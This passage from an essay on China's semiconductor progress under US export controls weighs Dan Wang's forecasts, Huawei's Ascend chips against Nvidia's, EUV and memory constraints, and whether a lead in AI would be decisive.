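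In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the required light but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters said the government wanted working chips by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. American Affairs cited the story as an example of press reports about Huawei's network that are "not wholly reliable". In August 2026 James said the prototype had still not produced any chips.

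The next public sign of progress came that October, when Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a prototype EUV light source. It produced 15 watts, and the company said that 90 per cent of it was Chinese-made (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). After eleven reflections, 0.3 watts would remain. Exposing a wafer would take about 17 times as long as with a 250-watt source. Langdao Silex expects to reach commercial production in three to five years.

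South Korean specialists were unimpressed. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He said a Korean company, Esol, could also claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production. Another professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. The experts Jo consulted doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

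ASML's history supports them. It shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC didn't use them for commercial production until 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype is at the stage ASML had reached in 2006, and China also takes 13 years, commercial production would begin in 2038. Low and colleagues also use the late 2030s as their starting estimate. China could be faster because it can follow ASML's technical route and spend heavily, or slower because its component suppliers begin from a weaker position.

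### Would China have done this anyway?

China's leaders wanted their own chip industry long before Washington blacklisted Huawei. Another article in American Affairs identifies a turning point around 2015 in Beijing's push to depend less on foreign suppliers. An advisory document for that year's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for China to master EUV by 2025. On this view, the restrictions only made an existing project slower and more expensive. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that controls can delay China's progress but doesn't think they can secure a lasting American lead.

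The best reply is that Beijing's wishes had little effect on what Chinese chipmakers bought. Fuller (2021) showed in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* that before the Huawei controls, the government made "appropriate nods" to the whole supply chain but spent mainly on design and fabrication. Significant money for equipment came only with the second round of the state's chip investment fund. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Chinese industry took up self-reliance reluctantly. In the judgement of American Affairs, the chip factories would have remained unwilling to rely on inferior Chinese tools if the United States had not imposed controls.

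Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. The restrictions slowed China's production of advanced chips and sped up its replacement of foreign chipmaking equipment. Wang's claim about customers depends only on the second effect, for which there is good evidence in etching and deposition.

In 2021 he also thought it likely that within a decade China would be more technologically advanced under the restrictions than it would have been without them. For chips, this looks doubtful so far. If ASML had been able to deliver EUV machines from 2019, SMIC could probably have reached smaller nodes sooner and at lower cost, though it would have remained just as dependent on ASML.

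EUV also shows that demand isn't enough. Nobody will sell China an EUV machine, so a Chinese maker would have no competition, yet EUV is where China has the furthest to go. DUV is a less settled case, because SMIC can still buy from ASML and has had little reason to depend on a Chinese machine. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and stops those sales, the company in Shanghai will be limited by its output of five machines a year rather than by a lack of customers.

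## Wang's forecasts and the record to 2026

Few of Wang's predictions about Chinese technology include a date or a number. These are the main ones since early 2021:

- Spring 2021: In *The Future Of Chips Is Overcapacity* (2021), a note for Gavekal's clients written during a worldwide chip shortage, Wang predicted a glut. In a decade, he wrote, supply "may look similar to steel today, with production in every major region".
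- End of 2021: China's chip industry "remains weak", Wang wrote in his annual letter, but a follower has "the easier task of reinventing existing technologies".
- July 2023: Wang expected China to "mostly patch up its strategic deficiencies", including those in chips. Chinese firms would be less profitable than ASML and TSMC and a few years behind, but their products would be good enough to leave China at "not too serious of a disadvantage".
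- July 2023: He also proposed a test for AI. If Chinese consumers still mostly lacked a homegrown alternative to ChatGPT at the end of the year, people should revise the idea that China is better than America at putting AI to use.
- Around 1 January 2026: In his 2025 letter, Wang still considered Chinese chips "substantially behind the west", but he expected the country's technological momentum to overwhelm more Western competitors "over the next decade".

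Wang's view on chatbots was the first to be tested. He suspected that Beijing was keeping them from the public for political reasons, but Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone that August.

The steel forecast runs to 2031. At the halfway point, TSMC has factories running in Arizona and Japan and is building one in Germany, so production has spread much as Wang expected. The glut has not reached AI chips, which were scarce in 2026.

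The forecast about good-enough products matters most and is the hardest to test. It has no deadline, and a lag of two years or six could count as "a few". It would clearly fail only if Chinese firms caught up with TSMC or fell much further behind. The prediction about profits is measurable. In 2025 TSMC kept roughly 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, and SMIC about 20. But the difference was already large in 2023, so Wang took little risk in predicting that it would last.

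Wang had good grounds for calling the industry weak in 2021. According to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), China bought $192.5 billion of chips that year, nearly 35 per cent of the world total, but companies headquartered in China produced chips worth only about 6.6 per cent of the country's consumption.

### Why he expects China to catch up

Wang sees China as having a follower's advantage, since it is climbing "a technological ladder that western firms have laid down". In 2023 he also pointed to its universities, which produce nearly twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as American ones. He doesn't expect ageing to stop China's technological progress, because advanced technology depends on a small part of the population. In his 2025 letter he cites South Korea, which is still very good at making electronics despite having one of the world's fastest-shrinking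 populations.

Another reason is that, according to Wang, Beijing is spending more than ever on chipmakers and research universities. He attributes China's successes of 2025 to investments made about ten years earlier, and expects today's spending to produce another decade of successes. He compares Chinese industry to a rising sea that softens many nuts at once, because skills and suppliers built up for one product help with the next.

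These reasons explain electric cars better than chips. China's main state chip fund dates from 2014, so chips have already had the ten years that Wang allows between investment and success, and he still lists them as an exception. China also can't follow TSMC's path at every step, because TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI processors with EUV machines, which China can't buy. Huawei therefore has to find methods that TSMC never needed. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that the company was closing the gap "by innovating chip architectures", according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Inventing new architectures is harder than following others, the task Wang described in 2021.

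In 2023, Wang saw politics as the main danger to China's technological momentum. He thought that momentum would survive slower growth, but was less sure it would survive Xi Jinping's third term. Entrepreneurs were moving abroad, and Chinese students in the United States told him their parents were urging them not to come home. New espionage and data laws were frightening foreign businesses. India had shut out many Chinese technology companies after a deadly border clash in 2020, and other markets were becoming less welcoming.

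By his 2025 letter, Wang thought entrepreneurs were in an even worse position, but he doubted that debt, demographics or even political collapse would stop China's technology industry. In AI chips, at least, the loss of foreign markets has done little harm so far, because Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers in China.

### Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's

AI processors are the hardest test of Wang's forecast because they are large chips that need scarce memory, and because Nvidia, the leader, improves its products so quickly. Huawei's line is called Ascend. By the specifications in Huawei's September 2025 roadmap, an Ascend 950, the current generation, performs about one petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) with 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI. The roadmap's next two generations can be matched with older Nvidia chips of similar speed:

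| Speed per chip, 8-bit | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 petaflops | H100, 2022 | Ascend 960, due 2027 |
| About 4 petaflops | B200, late 2024 | Ascend 970, due 2028 |

This puts Huawei four to five years behind, if it keeps to its schedule. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has moved the training version of the 960 forward by three calendar quarters, so it may do slightly better. The lag is shorter with 16-bit numbers. At that precision, the older Ascend 910C, which Huawei began shipping in volume in 2025, reached about four fifths of the H100's speed.

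Huawei's chips can gain on Nvidia's in relative terms while falling further behind in absolute terms, so the same chips can support both an optimistic and a pessimistic story. If Huawei doubles its chip's speed from 1 to 2 petaflops while Nvidia improves by 60 per cent, from 4.5 to 7.2, Huawei's chip rises from 22 to 28 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's, but the absolute gap widens from 3.5 to 5.2 petaflops. With the same starting speeds and the same doubling by Huawei, any Nvidia improvement between 22 and 100 per cent would narrow the relative gap and widen the absolute one.

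Nvidia has improved faster than that. It specifies about 17.5 petaflops for Rubin, the generation it announced for 2026, which is almost four times the speed of the B200 from two years earlier. Huawei also plans to quadruple its speed between 2026 and 2028. If both companies continue at this pace, Nvidia's chips will remain about 17 times as fast, and the gap will grow from 16.5 to 66 petaflops. At this pace speed doubles every year, so a chip that is four years behind has a sixteenth of the leader's speed.

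Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips. Its SuperPod design will soon connect as many as 100,000 in a cluster. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told clients that the effective gap was narrowing across whole systems. This approach uses a lot of electricity, but China has plenty. Wang notes that its generating capacity was more than two and a half times America's in 2024. The shortage of chips is a bigger problem. Matching 10,000 B200s takes about 45,000 Ascend 950s, even if the larger cluster loses no time to coordination.

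### Output and memory

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, now plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips into a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Huawei's output has probably grown since Kessler spoke, but not by enough to meet demand. The company recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were in short supply.

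Nvidia, by contrast, sold $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips in China in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them.

Huawei looks much stronger in market share. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported that some analysts expect Chinese companies to reach that share. That would be a real success for indigenization, but it wouldn't show that buyers were getting enough chips, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia leaves even if Huawei makes no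 more chips.

Memory limits both the number of AI chips Huawei can finish and how well they work. To produce each word, a language model has to read its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Huawei promises in its roadmap that the 950DT's memory will deliver four terabytes a second. At that speed, a model that reads 100 gigabytes for each word can give a single user at most 40 words a second, however fast the processor is. The memory in Nvidia's B200 is about twice as fast.

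High-bandwidth memory is also hard to make. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 95 per cent chance of working, about a third of the stacks fail. American controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest products of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Ascend 950 is the first Huawei AI chip to use memory the company designed itself, but Huawei has said little about how it makes that memory or how much it makes.

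TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking as "severely constrained". It says the same of the packaging that places a processor and its memory side by side on a densely wired base. China's strength in ordinary packaging therefore doesn't solve the problem for AI chips.

### Training

Once a company has trained a model, it can run separate copies on separate groups of chips. Training is harder because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results for weeks. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times.

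Software is part of the reason. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less common outside China. Beijing encourages developers to switch and pays up to half the electricity bill of data centres that use Chinese chips, according to a think tank analysis by Bruegel summarised in 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026).

Chinese companies have nevertheless started to train large models on domestic chips. China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for a model with 285 billion parameters, and the delivery company Meituan used 50,000 Chinese processors for LongCat 2.0. 정 (2026) gave both examples in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, a South Korean article based on Chinese state media. They show that training on domestic chips is possible, but not that it is as fast or as cheap as training on Nvidia's. Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China’s AI shifts to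 software-hardware synergized iteration* that Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave his own new model, M4, 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint.

The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), published on 18 November 2026, also concluded that Huawei and its competitor Cambricon still trailed Nvidia and AMD. According to Stan, the commission called the gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to export controls.

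The commission's evidence includes repeated attempts by Chinese military buyers to get Nvidia chips, from the A100 to the H200, between 2019 and 2025, as 吳 reported in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026). Few customers have a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, so their preference for Nvidia is strong evidence that the domestic alternatives were worse. However, the records end in 2025, before the Ascend 950 was available.

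### Those who expected less, and those who expect more

In 2021 Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, thought China was unlikely to "wriggle free of its chip chokepoints anytime soon". It expected China's competitors to benefit from Western governments' new spending on chips, and suggested that 2021 might turn out to be the high point of China's competitive position. Five years later, China still depends on foreign suppliers for most lithography machines and has too little advanced memory. But its position has improved since 2021, as SMIC has reached smaller nodes and Chinese toolmakers have gained customers. That progress fits Wang's forecast better than Rhodium's.

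*The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, argued that American sanctions had driven China to finance a complete alternative and that China had already "managed to pull it off". It predicted that CXMT would make 15 per cent of the world's ordinary working memory by 2026, and that CXMT's stockpile of older Japanese machines would be enough for domestic high-bandwidth memory in time for the next Ascend chips. Huawei did put its own memory design into the Ascend 950, so the article was at least partly right about the direction, but the shortages of 2026 make its claim of success look premature.

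Huawei has set itself an even higher target, launching a three-year campaign to overtake Nvidia. But its own roadmap shows that the Ascend 970 will be slightly slower in 2028 than the chip Nvidia began selling in late 2024. Huawei could still outsell Nvidia in China or build larger clusters, but neither would contradict Wang's forecast of products that are good enough but not the best.

### What "good enough" means

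Wang is probably right that a lag of a few years does little harm for products like the chip that controls a car's brakes. A chip sixteen times as fast wouldn't stop the car any sooner, and the manufacturer might prefer the cheaper part.

A chip can also win a market without being the best. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled that small American phone companies kept buying from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, after a 2012 warning from Congress, because the equipment was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it.

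Frontier AI is different because developers can always use more computing power. A training run that takes three months on the leader's chips would take four years on the same number of chips a sixteenth as fast. A developer could use sixteen times as many chips instead, but Huawei can't make enough of them. Slower chips are less of a problem for running finished models, which is what DeepSeek mostly uses them for. Even then, a good enough chip has to be available at a reasonable price, and a 60 per cent price increase suggests that Huawei hasn't managed this yet.

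So even if Wang is right about the length of the lag, he could be wrong about how much it matters. For AI, the lag's importance depends on how long an American lead would last and what the United States could do with it.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

In his 2025 letter, Wang discussed the belief, common in Silicon Valley, that AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. He traced the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI might create such a lead by repeatedly improving itself until competitors could no longer catch up. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* attributes a version of this view to Jake Sullivan and to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, such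 ideas shaped the Biden administration's decision to use chips as a chokepoint.

Wang accepts that chip controls make sense on this view. If the contest will be over in a few years, it hardly matters that the controls also push China to build its own supply chain, because the replacements will come too late. But he doubts the contest will end that way. Chinese AI models are behind American ones, he writes, "but not by years". If an American lab built a superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States could not keep its monopoly, just as it could not with the atomic bomb.

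He also expects China's abundant electricity and its companies' use of AI in robots and factories to matter once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) supports his point about industrial use, suggesting that the data it produces could give China growing advantages even if American models remain better on benchmarks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise describes China as competing mainly through cheap models and wide deployment.

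The comparison with the bomb is the weak point. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States, but a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone design the next one, whereas AI can do AI research. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast and a competitor gets the same AI six months later, the leader will already have made five years of progress at the old speed. The competitor also needs chips to run its AI researchers, so with fewer or slower chips it may keep falling behind even after it has the same software.

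Chinese labs may also find it harder to keep up with American ones than Wang assumes. They have trained mostly on Nvidia chips, including some in foreign data centres that Washington is now trying to stop them from using. The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher rules, but if it is even partly right, American labs could slow their Chinese competitors by keeping their best models to themselves. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips are good enough for frontier AI.
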